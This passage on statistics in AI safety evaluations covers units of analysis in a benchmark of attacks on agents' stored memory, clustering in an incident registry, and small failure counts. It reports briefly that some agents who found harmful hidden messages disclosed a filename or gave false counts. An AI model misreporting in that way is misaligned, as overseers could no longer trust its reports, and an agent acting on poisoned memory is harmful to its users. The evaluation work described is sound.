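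Benchmarks often have several possible units. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a test of attacks on agents' stored memory, has 235 families of scenarios, which yield 1,016 cases and 1,891 test instances. Some instances have more than one query. If no attacks succeeded, the upper bound would be about 1.3% with families as the unit and 0.16% with instances. The attack success rate in *MemForm* uses another denominator, the queries that a model answers correctly both without memory and with clean memory. Because that set differs between models, Pan and colleagues warn that the rates are not a direct ranking of safety.

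Some papers from autumn 2026 do report clustering. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogs public records of failures and vulnerabilities in AI agents. In its main group, 81 of 336 records (24%) involved harm that actually occurred, with a 95% Wilson interval of 20% to 29%. Because many records came from the same websites, the paper also reports an interval based on resampling whole websites. This interval is 15% to 38%, about 2.5 times as wide, which implies a design effect of about 6. The 336 records therefore carry roughly as much information as 50 independent ones. Under different rules for including records, the share ranged from 22% to 38%. The paper presents all these figures as describing what people disclosed, not as estimates of how often agents fail.

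In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) used two kinds of statistical model to compare groups of language models. They scored 4,134 responses by 18 language models to 230 requests for advice, looking for answers that offered comfort in place of the help the user wanted. They fitted a logistic mixed model with an effect for each scenario, then cross-checked it with a regression that used cluster-robust standard errors. They also had outside raters rescore a subset of the responses. For the strongest group of language models, the failure rate in that subset was 4.2% by the researchers' scores and 8.3% by the outside raters'. These rates would match one and two failures in 24 responses. At such low counts, a disagreement about one response can double the rate.

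*When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) reports 6 harmful outcomes in 512 trials where an agent found a harmful message, a count very close to the running example. The pooled Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.43% to 2.5%. Five of the six outcomes came from Gemini and one from Qwen. Four were disclosures of a filename and two were false counts. All six occurred when the agent had no policy on reporting such messages, so the rate without a policy must be higher than 6 in 512. The paper also states that matched sessions "do not constitute independent harm mechanisms", so even the interval for a single condition would need to allow for clustering.

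Publishing such details need not take much space. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to METR's analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can refit the curves. The 40-by-25 evaluation would need only one line, saying that each prompt got 25 responses and that 5 were harmful for one prompt, 1 for another and none for the other 38.
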